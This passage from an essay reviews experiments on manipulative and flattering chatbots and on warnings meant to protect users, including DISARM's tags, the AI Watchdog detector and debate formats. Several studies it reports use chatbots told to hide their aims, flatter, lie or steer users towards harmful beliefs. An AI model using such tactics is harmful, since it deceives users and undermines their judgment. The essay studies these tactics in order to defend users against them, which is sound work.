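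Half of the persuasive effect remained despite the card. Some of that may be reasonable, since the chatbot argued from evidence and people can learn from a biased source. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the card reduced the effect. Learning that the chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose might put people off more than the purpose itself.

### What Article 50 requires

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled the AI label on a European rule that took effect two days after their fieldwork ended. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires companies that provide AI systems for direct use by people to design them so that users are told clearly, and no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The requirement does not apply where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".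 The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice has to tell users that the system is artificial, not human. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough. One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually do, but providers will probably need to repeat it in riskier settings, such as companion apps, health advice or long conversations with people in distress. Providers can omit the notice only where an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt left" that they are dealing with an AI.

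None of this requires a provider to tell users what the system is trying to achieve or how it tends to behave. The European Commission says one purpose of the rule is to avoid overreliance, but two experiments found that an AI notice alone did not measurably reduce it in a chat. The rule could still help someone on the phone with a convincing synthetic voice, who may not know they are talking to an AI. Neither experiment tested that situation.

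Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from another EU law, the 2024 regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to identify adverts as political and name the sponsor. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require a campaign to disclose its chatbot's aim and instructions. They argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, since a dishonest operator could misreport the aim or instructions.

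This would help against a campaign or an advertiser. It might not help the user with the brother, because nobody told their chatbot to break up a family, and an honest disclosure of its instructions might reveal only that it aims to be helpful.

### Tags, scans and a summary

Smith and colleagues went further and pointed out manipulation as it happened. Their 488 participants, all in the United States, asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. For example, it nudged people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Everyone sent seven to ten messages, and about half the participants used an interface called DISARM.

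With DISARM, a notice interrupts the chat after the third reply. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in its latest reply. After that, the user can consult three things:

- **Tags** appear under any reply that uses a manipulative tactic, and class the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social.
- **Scans** open when the user clicks on a reply. They highlight the phrase in question, name the tactic, and explain how it may be working on the reader and which hidden aim it may serve.
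- **A summary**, laid out like a nutrition label, gives the share of replies that used a tactic and lists the tactics and hidden aims so far. It ends with a note on what a healthier assistant would have done.

An earlier version also had a detailed panel beside the chat, which Smith and colleagues dropped after 12 people tried it. The participants rarely used the panel, and some found the amount of information overwhelming. They did read the tags, which sat directly under the text they were already reading, and opened scans when they wanted more. One said that a tag had named a feeling of being pushed that they could not explain. A running list of assumptions beside the conversation about the brother could easily be neglected, as the panel was.

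On a scale from 0 to 100, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's harmful belief, compared with 3.3 points for people with it. People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less and found its advice more biased. People's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, so DISARM did not leave them generally unsure of themselves.

This is the largest protective effect of the four experiments, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The labels came from the manipulating chatbot's own plans. Before each reply, it wrote down its tactic and aim, and DISARM turned that plan into tags and scans. An outside observer of a real chatbot would not have such a plan.

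The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so part of the 12-point difference may come from it easing the pressure after a tag prompted someone to object. A more persistent manipulator might have narrowed the difference. Everyone with DISARM got the notice, tags, scans and summary together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them people needed.

### A dog that barks at manipulation

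A warning system for real conversations would have to work from the text alone. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system as a cartoon dog beside the chat. A separate AI model checks each reply for five manipulative patterns: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful. When it finds one, the dog barks, names the pattern and asks the user a question about the reply.

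The 150 participants each planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used the five patterns at set points in each task. After each one came a decision, such as which of two hotels to book, which the researchers used to measure compliance. Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative. There were five groups of 30:

| Help that participants received | Compliance | Manipulative messages they flagged |
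|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| A briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| The briefing, plus writing an example of their own | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warnings reduced compliance significantly. The difference was clearest when people chose a hotel. The chatbot praised one that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative, and half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings.

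Requiring a written reply had no detectable further benefit, even though forcing people to think had reduced overreliance in the experiment on meals. This doesn't show that requiring a reply does harm, because with 30 people in each group, the gap between 53.7% and 63.0% could easily be chance. So could the gap between the briefings and no help. The experiment could detect only fairly large effects, so it is best read as evidence that a brief, well-timed warning can work.

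Across the five groups, 80% of people flagged no messages, and no form of help changed this significantly. People who had dismissable warnings later rated manipulation as slightly less present than people who had no help. But flagging may be a poor measure for people the dog had just warned, since they had little reason to report a message it had already marked.

### Comparing the notices

| Experiment | Content of the notice | When users saw it | Result |
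|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | This is AI | Throughout the chat | No detectable change |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | This AI may flatter you | Throughout the chat | Trust fell, but feeling right and willingness to make amends did not change significantly |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is AI | Before and throughout the chat | Attitudes moved 13.1 points, against 12.6 with no notice |
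| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This AI has orders to change your opinion, and here they are | Before and throughout the chat | Attitudes moved 6.3 points |
| Smith and colleagues | This reply uses a tactic, and this is the aim it may serve | From the third reply on | Beliefs moved 3.3 points, against 15.3 with no notice |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Here are five patterns to watch for | Before the chat | No significant change |
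| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | This reply may contain one of those patterns | Straight after the reply | Compliance was 53.7%, against 71.7% with no notice |

The notices that worked all identified the specific position a chatbot was pushing or the specific reply in which it was pushing it. Readers who see a banner that a chatbot "may" flatter can still assume that it flatters other people. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on people's tendency to accept that a bias exists but doubt that it applies to them.

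But specificity is not enough by itself. In a shopping experiment described in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% when sponsored products were only placed prominently in search results. Another group was explicitly warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the labels did not significantly reduce the effect. One reason may be that they marked the products but not the sentences that oversold them.

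The kind of influence probably matters more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot and the one that Smith and colleagues built both had a hidden aim, and learning about such an aim gives people a reason to reinterpret everything the chatbot has said. Flattery has no hidden aim to disclose, because it pushes users towards what they already want to believe. Across all groups in the dog experiment, people went along with the chatbot in 77% of decisions that followed flattery, but in only 29% of those that followed brand favouritism. This is only suggestive evidence that the kind of influence matters, because the decisions themselves also differed.

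The beliefs also differed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, and Smith and colleagues steered people towards topics on which they had weak opinions. Opinions like these are easy to change, so there is a lot of change for a notice to prevent. People hold more firmly to their view of their own conduct in a quarrel, and find it painful to give up.

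The timing of warnings explains less than it might seem to. In the dog experiment, warnings given straight after a reply worked best, but not significantly better than a briefing beforehand. The card about the campaign's chatbot worked even though people read it before the conversation.

Some of the apparent resistance may also be politeness towards the researchers. People who have just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion, and are then asked the same question again, can guess which answer would look independent-minded. Both experiments that measured belief shift asked straight after the chat. The people who saw warnings about flattery could have made a similar guess, yet they barely changed their answers. But admitting fault in a real quarrel is harder than moving a slider about tax policy. Politeness is a less plausible explanation for people's choice of hotel, though nobody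 had to stay in the one they chose.

### Noticing without resisting

In these results, noticing a chatbot's influence and resisting it were separate, though designers often treat them as one. People warned about flattery noticed it, in the sense that they thought less of the chatbot, but they were about as convinced as everyone else. People with the barking dog followed fewer bad recommendations but didn't report more manipulation. In the same experiment, people who were better at telling true news headlines from false ones flagged slightly more messages, but they followed the chatbot just as often.

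Earlier research on AI labels suggests the same. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites several studies in which disclosure changed people's judgments of AI-made content more readily than their decisions to select or share it.

Noticing flattery may achieve so little because it doesn't give users the facts they are missing. Suppose the user with the brother decides at turn thirty that the chatbot is a flatterer. They then give its praise less weight, but the list of times the brother let them down is still on the screen, and every item on it is true. They still don't know what the brother thought the money was, which is the fact that would change their view. Ibrahim and colleagues add that flattery may work through feelings of being understood, which the warnings did not change, and cite research in which flattery affected people's behaviour even when they knew it was insincere.

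A fact-checker who warns people about a false claim can also give them the correct information. Smith and colleagues point out that someone who learns that a chatbot is manipulating them has no equally obvious next step. They also cite research in which people felt more pressure to take advice they distrusted after a human adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, perhaps because refusing would look like an accusation.

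What DISARM's users wrote supports this. Smith and colleagues sorted 1,927 of their messages by what each one did:

| What the user's message did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Went along with the chatbot | 40.5% |
| Argued with the content of its advice | 28.4% |
| Redirected it, for instance by asking for other options | 24.0% |
| Expressed a feeling, such as disbelief | 7.0% |
| Challenged its motives | 4.6% |

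The count includes messages people sent before the first notice, so it overstates how many went along after a warning. Still, even with the chatbot's tactics labelled on the screen, users argued about what it said roughly six times as often as they asked why it said it. People who went along more also moved further towards the harmful belief. That may be because arguing protects people, or because people who were already sceptical argue more.

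Smith and colleagues propose turning the most common forms of resistance into tools, so that users could ask for another perspective or demand evidence without having to find the words. They also think the system should respond by dropping the argument or handing the conversation to a different AI agent, so that the user doesn't have to keep resisting the same push. DISARM helps people notice and object, but it does nothing to ensure that their objections have an effect. It could also keep people in a bad conversation by implying that it is safe to stay, a risk that Smith and colleagues call a "protective honeypot".

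### Getting used to warnings

All of these experiments measured reactions in a single sitting, but people tend to stop noticing a warning they have seen many times, an effect known as habituation. The European Commission's guidelines give this as a reason to keep AI notices proportionate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that changing a warning's appearance slows habituation. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded far fewer warnings when the warnings appeared at a quiet moment than when the warnings interrupted a task.

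The dog's frequent barking would try users' patience. Judging by the figures for the group with dismissable warnings, it barked about 13 times in 28 replies, including about four times at replies with no scripted manipulation. Two people who checked a sample of such replies found something manipulative in only 2% of them, so most of those four barks were probably false alarms. Thirty people had these warnings for half an hour, but someone who uses a chatbot every day might well mute the dog within a week.

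DISARM interrupts only once and leaves its tags in the background, a design chosen after complaints about repeated warnings in the pilot. This should slow habituation, but people can stop noticing tags too. Repeated scans could also help if they teach people to recognise tactics themselves. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the effect would fade, last or grow, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect in their study may weaken.

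### How well software can spot manipulation

The most effective notices require a way to identify which replies need one. Smith and colleagues tried to do this without using the chatbot's own plan, but could not. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and compared their labels with each other's and with a language model's. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two researchers, but only between 0.01 and 0.11 for the language model and the researchers, which is barely better than chance.

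Poonsiriwong and colleagues had more success with a simpler task. They chose the best of nine models, which agreed with their script on 92% of replies in a preliminary test and about 80% during the experiment. A model that never flagged manipulation would have agreed on 64%, because 18 of the 28 scripted replies contained no planned manipulation. Their human raters agreed with each other much better than those in the DISARM project, at 0.78, probably because the patterns were blatant, such as the chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread.

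Newer models may detect manipulation better, but a detector has no firm standard to meet if two researchers who designed the interface agree only moderately on what is manipulative. The conversation about the brother would be harder still, because it contains no hidden aim and perhaps no tactic that either system would recognise, only a question that nobody asked. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues suggested that even a perfect detector of tactics might miss much of what influences people. A notice such as "Nobody has established that this was a loan" would suit the case better than any of the notices in these experiments, but nobody has tested whether users would act on it.

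### What a longer trial would measure

A trial that could settle this dispute would follow people for several weeks while they used a chatbot for their own questions. It would randomly assign them to get no notice, a general warning about flattery, or notices on particular replies. The notices on particular replies should come from a detector that reads only the text, with its mistakes left in, because a real product would have the same kind of detector. Some participants should talk to a chatbot that does not flatter or steer, to show whether the warnings also put people off good advice.

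Researchers would need to measure users' beliefs before the conversation, straight after it and again some days later, ideally in a separate survey that doesn't mention the chatbot, so that users are less tempted to look independent-minded. The researchers would also record what users did. In a quarrel, the important facts are whether the user asked the other person for their side, sent the angry message, and regretted it a month later.

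To measure habituation, the trial could compare how people respond to the first warning and the thirtieth, and count how many have switched the warnings off by then. It should let people leave whenever they like, which DISARM prevented by requiring at least seven messages, and record when and why they leave. It should also record what happens after an objection, since a user who notices and pushes back may still get an apology and the same advice.

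Such a trial would have to be large. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people for each of four groups to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, and they still could not tell whether a warning makes people slightly less sure that they are right.

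## Are these features persuasion too?

A warning that stops a campaign's chatbot from changing someone's mind also affects what that person ends up believing. So does a question about whether the brother thought the money was a gift. Designers who set out to protect users from one influence may therefore just replace it with their own. As an argument, the objection runs like this:

1. A conversation contains more assumptions, counterarguments and open questions than any feature can show.
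2. Somebody therefore has to choose among them, either directly or by training a model that does.
3. The choice affects what the user concludes.
4. Users see the feature as help with their own thinking, so they are less on guard against it than against advice.
5. The feature can therefore steer them more easily than advice could.

Suppose the system can ask only one question at turn twenty-five. "Did he ever agree to pay you back?" will probably make some users reconsider the break, while "How would you feel if he did this again?" will probably make them more determined to go through with it. Neither question states an opinion, and a designer could defend asking either.

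The objection combines three claims: that these features change beliefs, that they change them in a direction somebody has chosen, and that they do so by means users would reject if they understood them. The first is hardly a criticism, since a feature that never changed anyone's mind would be useless. Only the third comes close to a charge of manipulation, and it needs the most evidence.

### When openness persuades

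Persuasion researchers have long compared one-sided messages, which give only the arguments for a claim, with two-sided messages, which also mention the arguments against it. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 543 people in China, who first read a false claim that doctors advise against flu vaccination in pregnancy. Some then read only evidence that the vaccine is safe, while others read a correction that acknowledged and rebutted common worries about it. The two-sided version was slightly more convincing, and its advantage did not depend significantly on whether the message's label named the chatbot DeepSeek, a government health authority or no particular source.

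According to *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, earlier research found that two-sided messages with a rebuttal were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones. Outside advertising, messages that mention the other side without answering it tend to be less persuasive. So "You may feel you owe him loyalty, but loyalty goes both ways" sounds more balanced than plain advice to cut the brother off, but it may well be more persuasive. A summary that lists "how much weight to give to family" as still open raises the same point without rebutting it.

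Restating the user's view could also make a system more persuasive. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends restating an opponent's position fairly, partly because people who feel understood are easier to persuade. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* tested experimentally how onlookers reacted, so the effect on the person addressed is still unknown. That effect would matter for any summary that begins by restating the user's view.

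Stating a position openly doesn't remove its influence either. *Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) describes a meta-analysis of 35 comparisons in which messages were more persuasive when they stated their standpoint more explicitly, even though this might seem to invite objections.

Explanations can backfire by making wrong advice more convincing. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which explanations sometimes made people defer more to an AI system because its output looked more authoritative. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people were much more likely to adopt an assistant's answer after a chat in which it argued for the answer than when it simply stated it. True answers were no more persuasive than false ones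 when simply stated, and in chats they were more persuasive only with people who were already very confident.

The evidence that disclosures backfire comes mainly from studies of human advisers, where admitting a conflict of interest can make people feel more pressure to take the advice. The recent experiments with chatbots did not find this effect. But a disclosure can still serve the company that issues it. *Immunizing with information* discusses messages that prepare users for a chatbot's failures, drawing on a theory of how to keep people's attitudes from changing. A notice that "this assistant can make mistakes" might protect the assistant's reputation more than it protects the user.

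It is harder to say whether openness earns undeserved trust. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that trust in an AI source often goes with greater influence. But the warnings about flattery lowered trust without clearly reducing influence, so the two don't always change together. The experiments on provocations and AI Watchdog gave only weak hints that protective features reassure people, so the fourth step of the argument is plausible but unproven.

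### Steering through the format

The second claim has better support. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. For three-quarters of the participants, a second AI agent called Yuu joined the chat and at first seemed doubtful too. In some versions, Yuu became persuaded at the third of five turns, as instructed, while in another it stayed unpersuaded to the end. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

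Participants' own acceptance jumped at the turn when Yuu gave in. Among people who had chatted with Yuu first, attitudes towards healthy eating improved by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu gave in than when it held out. However, attitudes did not improve significantly more with the persuaded Yuu than with no second agent. The stubborn Yuu had a clearer effect, reducing attitude change by 0.36 points compared with having no second agent.

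That result is awkward for designers who want to add a sceptical companion to a chat. A devil's advocate or a barking dog may protect users partly because people copy the doubts of whoever is beside them, whether or not those doubts are sound. Yuu also raised questions and counterarguments, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of copying from the effect of reasoning.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a chatbot can affect political attitudes without having a fixed political side. The researchers assigned some of the 527 American participants to defend their own view on issues such as postal voting, and others to argue against it. Most argued with a chatbot that took the side opposite their assigned one, while 58 wrote essays without AI.

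People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side, and warmed more to its supporters, than people who argued against theirs. Both differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation. This contradicts classroom research in which arguing the other side made students more open-minded. The likely reason is that people defending their own view heard a capable chatbot attack it, while the others heard the chatbot support what they already believed. A collaborative tone helped people who argued against their own view but made no significant difference to the rest.

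The best format also depended on what the researchers measured and when. In an exploratory analysis, people who had argued against their own view became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives in the two weeks after the first session. People who defended their own view against the chatbot were afterwards slightly less supportive of democratic norms than those who defended it in an essay. A designer who chooses a format therefore also chooses which of these effects to favour. In the brother's case, asking the user to argue for him while the chatbot defends the break could strengthen the case for the break.

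These experiments provide less evidence about the third claim. Participants did not know that Yuu was following a script. Zhu and colleagues told people they were being recruited to provide data for AI training, and revealed only afterwards that the study was about attitudes. Such concealment is common in research, but users might well object to it in a product. In both experiments, the researchers did not ask participants whether they would have accepted the method, or test whether it still worked once participants knew about it.

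### Reasons that users can check

Defenders of these features can accept the first two claims but reject the third. Someone who tells a friend that a bridge is closed deliberately changes the friend's route, but the friend can go and look at the bridge. On this view, influence respects autonomy when it works through reasons that people can check and reject. The question about repayment meets this standard because it points the user to a fact, and the answer might strengthen the case against the brother.

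One sign that an influence works this way is that it survives disclosure. Another is that it weakens when the reasons are missing. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested both with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their evidence, rated their belief from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model that argued against it, and rated it again. In the first study, of 1,290 people, the researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time:

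| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| The AI only informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 points |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 points |
| The researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 points |
| People know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| The AI persuades without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 points |

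Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. Without evidence, the AI turned to stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, which had little effect. When people explained what had persuaded them, they mostly mentioned facts and logic.

In a second study of 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the person's theory produced an estimated 79% of the standard conversation's effect, so most of the influence did not depend on a long exchange or growing rapport.

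This is strong evidence that people respond to relevant reasons even on subjects where they have a reputation for ignoring them. The result for disclosure is less certain, because the first study could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more. The data don't rule out that telling people about the AI's aim halved its effect, as a fuller disclosure did for the campaign chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

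*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) argues that experiments like these measure whether beliefs change but not how people interpret the source. Some users may weigh the evidence, while others may defer to a machine they think knows everything. In transcripts from an earlier study by Costello and colleagues, Wardle, Brown and Scales also found people who resisted because the chatbot seemed naive. One told the chatbot that it saw everything "as sunshine and rainbows".

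Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI increased the effect. But even among people with fairly low trust, belief fell by about 10.7 points more than in the comparison groups across three experiments. Deference may help the AI persuade people, but the effect doesn't seem to require much of it.

### Reasons that nobody checks

Giving users reasons they can check does little to protect them if they don't check them. The AI in the conspiracy experiments argued against theories that were mostly false, whereas Jones and colleagues studied what happens when an AI argues for falsehoods. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie.

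In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against the participant's original answer. It persuaded 95% of people if it had been right on the first four questions, and still persuaded 61% if it had been wrong on all four. It persuaded people of false answers 82% of the time and true answers 76% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

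When participants did not learn the correct answers, a good record no longer made the assistant more persuasive. An assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Participants in the first experiment also couldn't tell whether a bad assistant was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead.

The set-up favoured the assistant, because the fifth question in these experiments was one on which the participant had little confidence, and conversations in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average. But many people ask an AI for advice when they are unsure. Few learn soon afterwards whether the advice was right, and someone who cuts off a brother may never find out what he thought the money was.

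Even good reasons may leave users no better at judging for themselves. Rani and colleagues (CHI 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and images were real. In three sessions, participants rated some items alone, discussed them with an AI that argued for the correct answer, then rated new items without help. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the AI's help. Their accuracy before the discussions did not improve significantly over the four weeks, and their accuracy on the new items afterward was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

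Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's ability to spot misinformation. The experiment cannot establish this, because it had no group that judged news for a month without AI, and boredom or harder items might explain the decline. It is easier to accept that the help produced no lasting improvement. A person can reach a true belief for good reasons and still need the AI to find the reasons next time.

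The AI's conversational style might affect how well users judge for themselves. In an exploratory analysis, people were better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards when the AI had asked guiding questions, and worse when it had asked how confident they were. Playing devil's advocate was also associated with worse judgments, especially during the discussion. The analysis compared many strategies and stages, so some of these patterns could be due to chance. Still, they suggest that designers shouldn't assume that challenging users' views always improves their judgment.

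### Selective scepticism and blanket distrust

If a feature merely pushes people away from the chatbot, it should reduce their acceptance of good and bad advice alike. A feature that helps them think should mainly reduce their acceptance of bad advice. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot give right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without the feature. The figures below are invented:

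| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions if the chatbot is right 80% of the time | If it is right 50% of the time | If it is right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | 80% | 60% | 72% | 60% | 48% |
| Good feature | 76% | 30% | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| Bad feature | 50% | 30% | 54% | 60% | 66% |

Both features halve the acceptance of wrong answers, so they would look equally good in an experiment that tested only wrong answers. But the bad feature also makes people reject many right answers. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, people would make better decisions with neither feature than with the bad one. Blanket distrust helps only when the chatbot is wrong more often than right.

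Basta and colleagues used the measure d′ to test whether models could tell valid corrections from invalid ones, and it also works for people. In this example, d′ rises from 0.59 to 1.23 with the good feature and falls slightly to 0.52 with the bad one, which makes people more suspicious without making them more discerning.

The experiments with DISARM and AI Watchdog measured resistance only to a chatbot that was steering people badly, so they can't show whether these features make people selectively sceptical or sceptical of all advice. The experiment on meals is more informative. Forcing people to think put them off some right suggestions, but it protected them from wrong ones more, so their scepticism was selective.

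A personal quarrel has no correct answer to score choices against, but researchers could write two versions of one. In the first, the brother reasonably believed the money was a gift, and in the second, he promised in writing to repay it. Participants would play the user and could look up these details if they thought to ask. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without the feature, 70% choose the break in both versions. A good feature might reduce this to 35% in the gift version but only to 68% in the other. A feature that reduced it to 40% in both would just be promoting reconciliation, whatever the facts.

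### Two advisers instead of one

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to this test. The researchers asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. In others, two AI systems debated each other for three rounds, and the participant could question both.

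Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. When the single adviser disagreed with people, it persuaded 75% of those who had been wrong and 51% of those who had been right. So people could partly tell good advice from bad, unlike those in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. The longer sessions and the advisers' access to reference sources may have helped.

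For people with mainstream views, the published figures make it possible to work out how each format affected right and wrong beliefs:

| People with mainstream views | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Started out right and ended up wrong | 36% | 13% |
| Started out wrong and ended up right | 42% | 43% |

The debate helped people keep right answers without making them less willing to give up wrong ones, as a good feature should. Among sceptics, its advantage in final accuracy was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

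Debate also weakens the objection that whoever picks the counterargument steers the user, because each side picks its own arguments and has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. But every debate in this experiment had one side arguing for the truth, whereas the single adviser was often wrong and had nobody to contradict it. Two agents debating whether to cut off the brother might both assume the money was a loan. Somebody also has to choose the question, and "Should you cut him off?" leaves out the option of asking him.

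### Who should control the features

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. The charge of paternalism is most serious for features that make users do something, such as wait a day before sending a message. It is weaker for a question they can ignore, although a chatbot that keeps asking about the brother after the user has answered also fails to respect the answer.

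Giving users control may not solve the problem, because the people who most need a challenge may be the first to switch it off. One solution is to let them decide in advance. On a calm day, a user could choose a setting such as "Ask me what I might be missing before I do anything that is hard to undo." If the question then appears late in a long conversation, it is there because the user asked for it. The user should still be able to override the setting, since people can have good reasons to change their minds.

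Developers have the most technical control and can fix problems fastest. They also choose the default settings, which most people probably never change. But a feature that sends users to a friend or a rival product may cost developers money. Developers could also present a feature that favours their own views as neutral help with thinking. Publishing the rule for choosing the AI's questions would help outsiders check for this, as would letting users ask the AI, "Why did you raise that?"

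A third party, such as a browser extension or another company's model, would not share all of these incentives. But it would need to read private conversations, and it might have its own agenda. Government control is more dangerous, because a ministry could use the technique that reduced belief in conspiracy theories to talk citizens out of a well-founded suspicion, especially if people find false arguments as convincing as true ones.

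Dividing control of a feature among users, developers and independent testers would reduce these risks. Users could decide when it may interrupt them, developers could build it, and testers could check whether it responds to the facts or always pushes the same way. The testers could use written cases, such as the two versions of the quarrel, instead of anyone's private conversations. When the versions differ only in how much the user values family, the testers would have no right answer to check against. The feature can ask what matters to the user, but it should then work from the user's answer.
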